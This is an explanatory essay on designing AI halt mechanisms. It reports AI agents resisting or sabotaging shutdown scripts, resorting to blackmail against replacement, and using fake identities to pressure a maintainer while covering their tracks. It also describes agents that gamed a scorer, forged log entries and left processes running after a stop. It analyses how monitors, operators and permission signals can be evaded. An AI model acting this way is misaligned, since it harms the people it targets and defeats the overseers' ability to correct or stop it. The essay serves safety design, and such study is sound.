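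In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best persuaders in most groups. The debaters chose the topics.

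| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with a neutral chat (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

A fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

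The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. The AI then did about as well as the coached debaters, who were the best-prepared people in the study, so an operator who limited the length of its replies would still face a persuader as good as they were.

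Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether participants felt the partner had lied. False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones.

Among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations after four and a half months. This is reassuring about elections but not about shutdown, because an argument against halting only has to persuade the operator until they close the alert.

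### Trained operators and automation bias

We can't assume that an AI could shift an operator's judgement by 13 points. These participants were paid volunteers discussing policy with strangers, with at most £1 at stake. An operator has training, written procedures and records to check, and often faces a question with a factual answer. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people may respond differently when the stakes are higher or when they already know the persuader.

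Other differences make the operator's position worse. She may have worked with the same AI for months and found it nearly always right. It probably knows more about the incident than she does, whereas participants in the policy discussions could know something about the subjects from the news. She may also have little time. If she has 30 minutes to explain an alert, as staff at OpenAI do, and the AI makes 37 claims about it, she has less than 50 seconds on average to check each one.

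People can also defer to a machine that does not try to persuade them. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of looking for other evidence. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that, in a simulated flight task, people with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid monitored the instruments less well than people without one. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and they followed wrong advice that contradicted both their training and accurate instruments.

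Training does not remove the problem, since professional pilots made the same kinds of errors when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested them in 1998. Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempts to make pilots more accountable had no significant effect. An AI with a good record could therefore mislead an operator with little argument on the one occasion that matters.

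None of these experiments gave trained staff real authority to halt an AI while it argued for continuing. They make it likely that the AI would have some influence on the staff's decision, but they don't show how much.

### A maintainer who refused

One incident in 2026 did involve an experienced person with real authority over something an AI agent was trying to get. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes a test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models, gave the agents internet access, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

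In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. Changes to the project needed approval from one of its maintainers, so the agent looked them up, created several fake identities, and used these to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

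AISI found no resulting harm but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, thanks to human vigilance. It also cautions against drawing strong conclusions from the incident, because some of the prompts wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution and AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. One refusal is also weak evidence of how often maintainers would refuse.

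Instead of forging an approval, the agent tried to get a genuine one from the right person, which signatures don't prevent. The maintainer was well placed to resist because the code was available to read and the project stayed safe as long as nobody approved the change. A shutdown operator is usually in the opposite position, because the AI keeps running until someone acts. An argument that makes the operator hesitate is therefore enough to keep the AI running, unless its permission to run expires without renewal.

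### Independent information

The most direct remedy is to give operators evidence that the AI didn't produce or select. In the persuasion example, suppose the operator also has her own test, which detects 80 per cent of unsafe systems and never flags a safe one. Of 100 systems, it flags 56 of the 70 unsafe ones and clears the other 14 along with all 30 safe ones. A cleared system is 68 per cent likely to be safe (30 out of 44), so she lets it run whatever the AI reports. The number of unsafe systems that run falls from 30 to 14, and the AI can't raise it by choosing a different test.

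The calculation assumes that the AI can't influence the operator's test. A separately recorded command log or a power meter may come close to meeting this assumption, although earlier sections showed that an accurate instrument can still measure the wrong thing. The operator's time is also limited, and an independent record helps her little if she reads only the AI's summary of it.

Companies could also restrict what the AI may send to the person deciding whether to halt it, for example to short answers to specific questions. The persuasion study suggests that this would remove part of the AI's advantage. It would also block some true explanations of false alarms, so there would be more false halts.

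### Two people instead of one

Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* that, after the maintainer incident, security specialists warned against approval processes that depend on one person's judgement. A two-person rule is the usual answer, but its effect depends on which decision needs two people.

Suppose an AI has a 20 per cent chance of persuading any one operator that a necessary halt is unnecessary. The figures in the middle column below assume that two operators are independent. Those in the last column are based on the beta factor from process safety and assume that half of the AI's successes come from an argument that works on both.

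| Rule | Halt fails, operators independent | Halt fails, half of successes shared |
|---|---|---|
| One operator decides | 20% | 20% |
| Either of two operators can halt | 4% | about 11% |
| Both operators must agree to halt | 36% | about 29% |

The 20 per cent is invented, but the order of the rows holds for any such figure. If two people must agree to a halt, the AI can prevent it more easily, because it needs to persuade only one of them. One person should therefore be able to stop the system, while continuing after an alarm should require two, although this produces more false halts. To keep the operators' errors separate, each should examine the evidence and record a decision before talking to the other, and they should not both rely on the same briefing from the AI. The fake identities in the AISI incident are a reason to confirm that the second approver is a real and different person.

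The online forum post *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* proposes encrypting all of a powerful AI's inputs and outputs and splitting the key among n people, any m of whom can use it together. These people watch the AI's behaviour and, if they see something bad, destroy enough pieces to make the key useless. If there are five people and the key needs three pieces to work, three people must destroy their pieces to stop the AI, so the AI can prevent a halt by persuading any three to keep theirs. If the key needed all five pieces, any one person could stop the AI.

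One commenter replied that people can detect bad behaviour only by reading the unencrypted output, which makes them the most vulnerable part of the scheme. The proposer agreed that the scheme doesn't solve this problem. The proposal is informal and would need enormous computing power, but the objection applies to any arrangement in which the people holding the keys also read what the AI writes.

### Criteria fixed in advance

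Operators can also decide what justifies a halt before any alarm occurs. A written rule might require stopping the system if two people can't explain an alert from independent records within ten minutes. The AI's explanation could tell them where to look, but it would not count as evidence. The AI then has less to argue about during the incident, because the operator only has to check whether the condition holds. The rule also gives the operator an instruction to halt, as Bartneck's participants had, and sets the burden of proof in advance.

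The persuasion model supports a high standard but shows a drawback of publishing it. An AI that knows the exact threshold can aim to just meet it. A company could keep the threshold secret, but the AI may infer it from past decisions, and outsiders would find it harder to check whether the company follows it. A strict public standard seems better than a lax secret one, since with a threshold of 99 per cent, even an AI that knows it gains almost nothing.

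A fixed rule is still a trigger condition, so it can miss dangers that its authors didn't foresee. Operators therefore need the freedom to halt for reasons the rule doesn't cover, but they should not be free to continue when it requires a halt.

Conitzer proposes a way to halt an AI in some cases without relying on operators. The AI's main goal would be to get itself shut down, and an easily escaped enclosure would keep it from the off switch. The enclosure might open when the AI solves puzzles about what people think, which would be easier than manipulating the people it talks to. An AI capable of manipulation would then switch itself off before manipulating anyone. Conitzer acknowledges that designers may misjudge which abilities are dangerous. The scheme also depends on giving the AI the intended goal, while a halt kernel is supposed to work even if the AI has a different one.

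He also asks whether people would study what happened after such a system shut itself down, or strengthen the enclosure and switch the system back on to get the work done. Operators face the same pressure to relax written criteria after every inconvenient halt. If the company uses the AI to analyse its false halts or draft the next version of the rule, the AI can influence the decision long before the next alarm. Any change to the criteria should therefore require approval from people who don't depend on the system's output, using evidence that the AI did not prepare.

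## Do current AI systems interfere with what would stop them?

The designers of a halt kernel assume nothing about the untrusted system, so they have to plan for one that tries to avoid being stopped. Experiments can show whether current AI models do this, but people use the results to support three claims: that models sometimes act against a shutdown, that they do so to keep running, and that they shape the signals a shutdown depends on. The third claim matters most for a halt kernel, but the second also matters because a model's motive helps predict when it will interfere.

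### A shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, an independent AI safety organisation, ran the best-known experiments. A model solved simple maths problems and ran a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, it received a warning that its next request would run a script to shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of the first 100 runs, according to Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance*. When the team added an instruction to "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sabotaged the script in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never resisted, with or without the instruction.

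The later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among those that sometimes subverted the shutdown. The rates depended heavily on how the researchers worded the instruction and where they put it. Models obeyed the shutdown instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers write standing instructions that are supposed to carry more authority than a user's message. News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* gives the figures for Grok 4, the most extreme case. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 92.6 per cent of trials at first, in 72 per cent after an explicit instruction to allow it, and in 97 per cent when the researchers moved that instruction to the system prompt.

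Some models act against a shutdown in some situations. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts this, but suggests that most of the results for 12 of the 13 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also asks whether such tests can support the much stronger claim that future systems will probably resist shutdown even when resisting would lead to catastrophe.

Palisade's setup was easier to defeat than a halt kernel should be. The model could edit the shutdown script, which running the script in a separate process beyond the model's reach would have prevented. The model also triggered the shutdown itself by requesting another problem, so it could delay the shutdown by not asking. Any kernel that waits for a message the untrusted system can withhold would have the same weakness.

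### Self-preservation or unclear instructions?

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, researchers at Google DeepMind argue that unclear instructions explain much of this behaviour. They built a similar environment and tested their company's Gemini 2.5 Pro with several versions of the instructions. They ran each version 1,000 times and counted how often the model accepted the shutdown immediately.

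| What the researchers told the model, or changed | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one after it is wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

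The 7 per cent figure for Gemini counts only immediate compliance. The researchers treated everything else as a failure, including attempts to save results or submit answers early, so the other 93 per cent of episodes were not necessarily sabotage. Palisade's figures count only successful sabotage, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable.

Gemini's written reasoning supports the DeepMind explanation. Whenever it failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wrote that it needed to complete its main task or avoid losing its progress. In 89 per cent of those episodes, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. The clearer wording also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 episodes.

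Even with no failures in 1,000 episodes, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3 per cent. The researchers say resistance could reappear with more episodes or in a modified environment. They don't rule out a mild preference for staying on, but think this environment is too ambiguous to measure it.

One reader replied that a model doesn't need a separate wish to survive, because staying on helps with almost any task and the model can work out each time that a shutdown would get in the way. A member of the DeepMind team answered that if a model takes its goal from the prompt, developers can also put a constraint there. The reader doubted that anyone could list every harmful action in advance. Their main disagreement is over whether plain-language constraints will keep working as models become more capable and take on longer tasks.

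The last row of the table is good evidence that these models weren't resisting simply to stay on, but it is also the case least like an emergency halt. An operator who stops an AI because it is dangerous will usually interrupt it during a task, so if unfinished work causes the resistance, resistance is most likely in an emergency.

The remedy also depends on wording. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than DeepMind's when the DeepMind team tried both in its environment. The team did not test Grok 4, which had still resisted shutdown in most trials when told to allow it. The problem may be less common in ordinary use. Kahn reports that separate Google DeepMind research found that companies' prompts almost never contain the goal-emphasising language that provokes scheming in tests.

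Unfinished work doesn't so easily explain the results of an experiment by Anthropic. Models working for a fictional company learned that a new system with the same goals would replace them. Most still resorted to blackmail, although nobody had given them an explicit goal. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others distrusted the claim that their replacement had the same goals. Anthropic thought the cause was probably a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the setup. Blackmail puts pressure on the person who decides whether to switch the model off, so it interferes with a triggering channel.

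### Shutting down another agent

In *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, released in September 2026, Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff tested whether AI agents would interfere with another agent's shutdown when no task was left unfinished. According to Financial Express, agents did so in 38.3 per cent of multi-agent runs across 17 models, compared with 8.4 per cent of control runs.

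etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026) explains that the researchers told the agents only to explore their environment, so that no task could compete with the shutdown. Sabotage became more common when there were more agents or when the shutdown looked more final. An explicit ban reduced it without eliminating it. It was also less common when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger, and much less common when the environment presented shutdown as routine.

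Giving the agents an unrelated task almost stopped the sabotage, which is reassuring because agents in commercial use normally have work to do. But sabotage rates rose again when the task triggered the shutdown. An AI assigned to supervise other agents and switch them off would be in that position. A company should therefore avoid having an AI agent carry out a shutdown, even if it uses an agent to recommend one.

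The result doesn't show that the agents were trying to keep themselves running, since they weren't the ones being shut down. In that respect it resembles the peer-preservation study, in which models inflated one another's scores. But having a peer can also change how a model responds to its own shutdown. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, self-preservation rose from 1 to 43 per cent in GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash when the scenario included a peer. Testing a model alone may therefore underestimate how strongly it would resist shutdown in a group.

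Some agents in the September study also discussed how to hide their sabotage to avoid setting off an alert, according to *ИИ иска право на самозащита*, a Bulgarian press report. This suggests they were willing to suppress a signal, although discussing it is weaker evidence than doing it. As Financial Express notes, the study took place in controlled environments and doesn't show that an AI could defeat a well-designed shutdown mechanism.

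### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The incident at Hugging Face in July 2026 left a detailed history of warnings and decisions, although it was not a shutdown experiment. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. Most of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Others used GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without direct internet access.

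For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reviewing what the agents did and why. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared server meant for distributing software. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

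The agents were mainly trying to fool the program that scored their work. Many had impossible tasks and looked for another way to get a passing score. They sought material on Hugging Face that would reveal how the scorer worked. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this account. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

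Wijk and colleagues also found behaviour that is hard to reconcile with a strong desire to keep running. Agents persuaded other agents that had little budget left to volunteer for risky experiments meant to benefit the group. Some volunteers crashed or ended their own runs in the process. The investigators could read what the agents had written but could not question the research model, so they could not test whether it would have resisted a shutdown.

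Instructions seem to have mattered here as well. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI says this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the company's production software and system prompt. These experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI ran them after it knew what to look for.

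### The signals that agents affected

The agents did interfere with one kind of signal, the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries that agents had created in about 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. All the cases they found were small tests. The agents believed that the scorer would read these records to check how they had solved their tasks, but OpenAI had not set up this check.

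In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was always to deceive an automated scorer. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. But a monitor might read the same record, and a false entry would mislead the monitor regardless of why the agent created it. An AI can therefore corrupt a triggering channel without intending to avoid a halt or even knowing that a halt kernel exists.

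OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the transcripts it gave to the investigators. Perhaps its monitors read a different log, or perhaps OpenAI means that agents could not change an entry after the system had recorded it, but its report doesn't settle the matter. Wijk and colleagues think a model checking for cheating would probably have used transcripts like the ones they received, so a cautious designer should assume that false entries could reach a monitor.

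A log kept outside an agent's workspace can still be wrong if the agent can influence the software that supplies the log's entries. The set-up for the deception and the agents' reasoning about it were still visible in the transcripts, so a monitor that read them in full might have become suspicious.

The 7 per cent figure is probably an underestimate. There was so much text that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, to search it. They found tampering that its search had missed and could not rule out that it had missed more. Their review also concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so it doesn't cover the events that led OpenAI to stop the evaluation on 19 July.

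### The signals that people received

OpenAI's report gives no indication that agents delayed or altered any of the warnings that reached its staff. It describes four warnings that came before the company stopped the evaluation.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The report describes no halt |
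| 27 June | A security alert about agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff linked it to ExploitGym and advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 5 July | An alert after heavy agent activity had made the software server unavailable | They took the server offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known weaknesses; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security alert about unusual account activity | They began stopping ExploitGym about five and a half hours later |

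The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach of Hugging Face. It was accurate, and the responders correctly traced it to agents that were using the server to communicate and to reach other parts of the network, but they judged that the run could continue. OpenAI doesn't explain this decision in detail, but signs of hacking may have looked less alarming during an evaluation of hacking.

On 5 July, responders learned that agents had gained administrator control of the server. They treated this mainly as a fault in the server and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. But the agents could still look for others and reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communication with one another. A trigger condition that covered this conduct, whatever software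 the agents used, might have stopped them.

The breach of Hugging Face followed between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether its data had been affected. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July.

The 19 July alert from OpenAI's security monitoring tool arrived at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool's sensors. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. OpenAI does not report that the agents used the sensor credentials or interfered with the tool. But while an operator waits for more information, a system may gain access to the channel that would have provided it.

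OpenAI says its present monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But an earlier page helps only if staff act on it. OpenAI's staff had an alert two weeks before the breach, so the new 30-minute limit for explaining an alert may matter more than the earlier warning. Even with that limit, nothing would force a pause if staff wrongly dismissed the alert within 30 minutes.

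OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals. It is now writing criteria for when staff must escalate an incident, which will cover attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised communication between agents. It is also clarifying who has the authority to pause the work.

### What was still running after the stop

Stopping the evaluation did not immediately stop everything connected with it. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six workloads models had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models. Six days later, they shut down another version they had since identified.

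*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that stopping an agent may not end the activity it started, because the agent may have delegated work, scheduled a future action or started a program that runs independently. Stopping the agent can even set off further activity. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents in the Hugging Face incident had prepared automatic processes that activated when an agent submitted its work, then sent information about the scorer back to the group after that agent had stopped running.

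A halt kernel that stopped only the agent named in an alert would have left such processes running. *Safe AI Evaluation* recommends that a shutdown cover supporting agents and any programs they have started, and that evaluators keep agents from reaching the shutdown controls or the records of what is running. If those records are incomplete, a halt that relies on them can appear successful while part of the system continues. A shutdown also cannot reverse what agents have already done to other organisations. By the time OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym, its agents had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

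## Does it help to halt unless permission keeps arriving?

Each workload connected with the Hugging Face attack could run until somebody found and stopped it. A halt kernel can instead let a system run only while permission keeps arriving.

If the kernel waits for a stop command, the untrusted system can keep running by blocking that command. Suppose instead that someone outside the system sends the kernel a permission at regular intervals, and each permission expires after a fixed time. The kernel tracks when the latest permission expires and halts the system if no new one has arrived by then. Blocking messages now causes a halt, so the untrusted system has to forge a permission or obtain a genuine one to keep running.

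| What the untrusted system does | If the kernel waits for a stop command | If the kernel needs fresh permission |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the messages | It keeps running | It halts |
| Forges a message | A forged "stop" causes a false halt | A forged permission keeps it running |
| Persuades the sender | The sender never sends the command | The sender renews the permission |

Requiring continued permission helps because an adversary who can disrupt the network may be able to block a stop message, but digital signatures make it impractical to forge permission. Under either design, the adversary could still persuade the people who control the signal.

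### Watchdogs, heartbeats and signed permissions

Engineers have long used devices that act when an expected signal stops. A watchdog timer is a circuit that restarts a computer unless its program keeps resetting the timer, which a frozen program can't do. Some safety circuits trip when they lose power. In many reactors, for example, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so a cut cable drops the rods just as a stop command would. The mechanism can still jam. At Salem in 1983, the worn relays failed to open the circuit breakers when their voltage disappeared.

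A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for AI agents, has a server mark an agent as unreachable after 2.5 intervals without a heartbeat, which allows for one lost message and some delay. But a heartbeat shows only that the agent is running, so the specification deals separately with agents that keep reporting while they are hung or compromised.

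Permission to run has to come from someone other than the AI, and the kernel has to check who sent it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) mentions an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A signature prevents that kind of impersonation, and a number used only once prevents an old permission from being reused. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), the chip chooses this number at random for each request, and the authority signs a licence for that number only.

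*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) describes a system for supercomputers that combines most of these ideas. A separate security device in each machine signs heartbeats that report whether it has detected tampering. A group of coordinating computers answers each clean heartbeat with a short permission, called a lease, and rejects any heartbeat whose serial number is not higher than the last one used. A supervising program pauses the job when its lease lapses and resumes it if a new one arrives. Metere, whose company makes the system, reports twelve live attacks, some involving colluding coordinators, and the job stopped safely in all of them. The design assumes that nobody can extract the device's key. Metere acknowledges that leases limit who may act but not what they compute, so a clean device can approve a harmful calculation.

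Expiry can also cut off programs that nobody knows about. In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, Deochake (2026) says that agents started by other agents can keep using their access for minutes to hours after an operator shuts the system down, because existing ways of cancelling credentials rely on contact with a central authority. In Deochake's scheme, an agent's credentials work only while its parent's heartbeat continues, and each service checks this with a stored key and its own clock. A leftover program would lose access even if nobody had a record of it, though it could still do work that needs no credentials. If the parent is an AI agent, the chain of heartbeats has to start with something outside the untrusted system.

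By contrast, the "Agent Kill Switch" from Salesforce's MuleSoft blocks an agent's credentials only after an operator orders a halt, according to Axios.

### How long can a system run after permission ends?

An operator withdraws permission by not renewing it. The system can then run until its last permission expires, and for as long after that as the kernel takes to stop it:

longest run after withdrawal = remaining validity + halting delay.

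In the worst case, the operator decides to stop the AI just after a renewal, when the permission is still valid for its full length. The total delay also includes the time the operator took to notice the danger.

Shorter permissions reduce this exposure but must be renewed more often, and any renewal message can get lost. The table assumes that the kernel takes ten seconds to stop the system and that the network loses one message in 10,000 at random.

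| | 24-hour permission, renewed daily | 5-minute permission, renewed every 5 minutes | 5-minute permission, renewed every 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest run after withdrawal | 24 hours 10 seconds | 5 minutes 10 seconds | 5 minutes 10 seconds |
| Renewals per year | 365 | 105,120 | 262,800 |
| False halts per year from lost messages | 0.04 | 10.5 | 0.003 |

Renewing early nearly eliminates false halts when the network loses only isolated messages. If a permission issued at noon lasts until 12:05 and the sender renews it every two minutes, the system halts only if the network loses the renewals at both 12:02 and 12:04. In practice, though, losses come in clusters. A ten-minute network failure would halt any system on five-minute permissions, however often the sender renewed them, but a system on 24-hour permissions would keep running if renewal began an hour before expiry.

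Operators can also avoid interruptions by storing permissions in advance, but this lets the system run for longer after the authority stops issuing them. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) suggests that a chip could store several licences and load the next one when the current one runs out. Seven stored 24-hour permissions would let the system run for another week.

The formula also depends on a clock that the untrusted system can't set back. The validity period has to start when the sender signs the permission, because otherwise the untrusted system could save it for later. Petrie's chips need no clock for this because each licence allows a fixed number of operations. That limits how much the chip computes but not for how long, so an allowance that lasts 24 hours at full speed lasts ten days at a tenth of that speed.

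### The driver's legs at Waterfall

On 31 January 2003, a passenger train from Sydney overturned on a curve near Waterfall, in New South Wales, Australia, at about 117 kilometres per hour. The driver and six of the 47 passengers died. The NSW Ministry of Transport's official investigation report, *Waterfall*, concludes that the driver had very probably become incapacitated with the power fully on. A later Special Commission found that he had had a sudden cardiac arrest, according to Research Data Australia.

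The train had a dead-man's system for this emergency. The driver had to hold a foot pedal in a middle position or keep a handle twisted. If he did neither, the system would cut the power and apply the emergency brakes. Pressing the pedal too hard would also stop the train.

The driver weighed about 118 kilograms. In simulator tests, a person weighing more than 110 kilograms could hold the pedal in position with the weight of their legs alone while pretending to be incapacitated. The pedals that investigators measured took about nine kilograms of force to set, but only about five to keep set. The train's dead-man's system passed its functional tests after the accident. It had probably detected the pedal's position correctly, but that position didn't show that the driver was conscious.

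An instructor had reported the problem in November 1988, the year the trains entered service. The manufacturer at first couldn't reproduce it, then accepted in 1991 that it was theoretically possible with a driver heavier than 115 kilograms. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had improved the system's safety by 2003. Some drivers also deliberately defeated the system by wedging a flagstick against the pedal. Investigators found matching wear marks in all 29 carriages they sampled and thought drivers had probably made most of them.

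Other trains had a vigilance control, a kind of watchdog timer for the driver. If the driver does nothing for a set period, it shows a light, then sounds a warning, then applies the brakes. A study for the Special Commission concluded that a vigilance control would have prevented the accident, in which the train overturned about 70 seconds after going to full power. The NSW Ministry of Transport warns that a train could overturn sooner elsewhere, possibly before the shortest vigilance cycle ended.

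As a general rule, a halt kernel's permission signal must not come from the system it guards. A dead-man's pedal can't follow this rule, because its purpose is to test the driver, so engineers can only make the signal harder to give by accident. A vigilance control works on drivers because an unconscious person can't respond to a light, but a dangerous AI can respond to almost any prompt, so its response isn't evidence that it should run. A company would break the rule if its AI ran the script that renewed the permission, or if the script renewed it whenever the AI reported that all was well.

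### Operating licences for AI chips

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes a security module on each data-centre AI chip that would block the chip unless it had an up-to-date licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. The main near-term purpose is to enforce export controls, so the expected adversary is a smuggler or the chip's owner. But blocking a chip would also stop any AI running on it.

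Petrie argues for the reversal because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. The same reason applies to a halt kernel. He would put thousands of small security circuits on each chip. Each circuit would control some essential function, so an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. Ten thousand such circuits would take up about 0.5 per cent of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

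Some proposed licences wouldn't fully stop the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) would let a chip either shut down or run at reduced capacity when its licence expired. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a design from the research organisation RAND in which an expired licence cuts performance to 1 per cent. That would make a stolen chip nearly worthless, but 10,000 chips slowed this way could still do the work of 100. That may be enough to keep an AI running, so a halt kernel needs the chip to stop completely.

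None of this is ready to use as an AI off-switch. CNAS says that existing chips have many of the necessary features, but that commercial versions generally can't withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Ansari classes off-switches built into chips as needing research and development, meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari expects the least mature mechanisms to take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Many countries would also refuse to give one authority the power to disable their chips.

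Long licences can also delay a halt. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that operators have time to repair a broken connection. The breach of Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, so a three-day licence issued on the first morning would have covered nearly all of it. Petrie also leaves open how the authority decides whether to renew a licence. That decision would still depend on the sensors, monitors and operators discussed in earlier sections.

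### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

The 30-minute rule that OpenAI described in August 2026 makes halting the default only after a severe alert, when staff are "expected to pause" the activity unless they can show that the alert is false. Before an alert, the system needs no permission to run, and a monitor that has failed looks the same as one that has found nothing.

The rule also depends on people to carry out the pause. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to a page within a short time. Without it, the system would keep running if a page reached nobody, so the rule is not yet fail-closed.

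OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, the activity would continue for an hour, plus the time the pause took. Automatic termination would shorten this delay only when staff failed to respond.

Under this rule, dismissing an alert works like permission that never expires. If the responders' decision on 27 June to let ExploitGym continue had been valid for only 24 hours, somebody would have had to reconsider it every day until the next alert, on 5 July. They might have made the same decision each time, but they would have had more evidence.

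### When renewal becomes routine

A permission that lasts five minutes needs 288 renewals a day. Even at one minute each, reviewing them would take nearly five hours, spread across the day and night. People would soon approve them without looking, or a company would have a machine do it. If the machine renews unless it receives an alarm, the untrusted system can keep running by suppressing the alarm, and requiring permission has achieved nothing. The machine should renew only when it has received recent evidence that conditions are acceptable, though that evidence can still be misleading.

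A company could require two permissions, one that a person renews daily after examining independent records and one that a machine renews every five minutes. To halt the system early, the person would tell the machine to stop renewing. That instruction is a stop command, and if the AI can block it, the system may run until the daily permission expires. The link between the person and the machine therefore needs as much protection as the kernel's inputs.

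An AI can also persuade the operator to renew its permission, including by showing her accurate but selective test results, as in the prosecutor model. Frequent renewal helps somewhat, because the AI has to succeed every time. If it had a 90 per cent chance each day of persuading her to renew when she ought to refuse, and the decisions were independent, it would have only a 48 per cent chance of getting through a week. But an argument that worked on Monday will often work again on Tuesday, so the AI's real chance would be higher.

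Expiring permissions also make it easy to force a false halt. An adversary only has to delay a few messages, whereas it would have to corrupt sensors if the kernel relied on readings. An AI could also delay messages without meaning to. If permissions had passed through the software server that OpenAI's agents put out of action in July 2026, the outage could have halted unrelated work.

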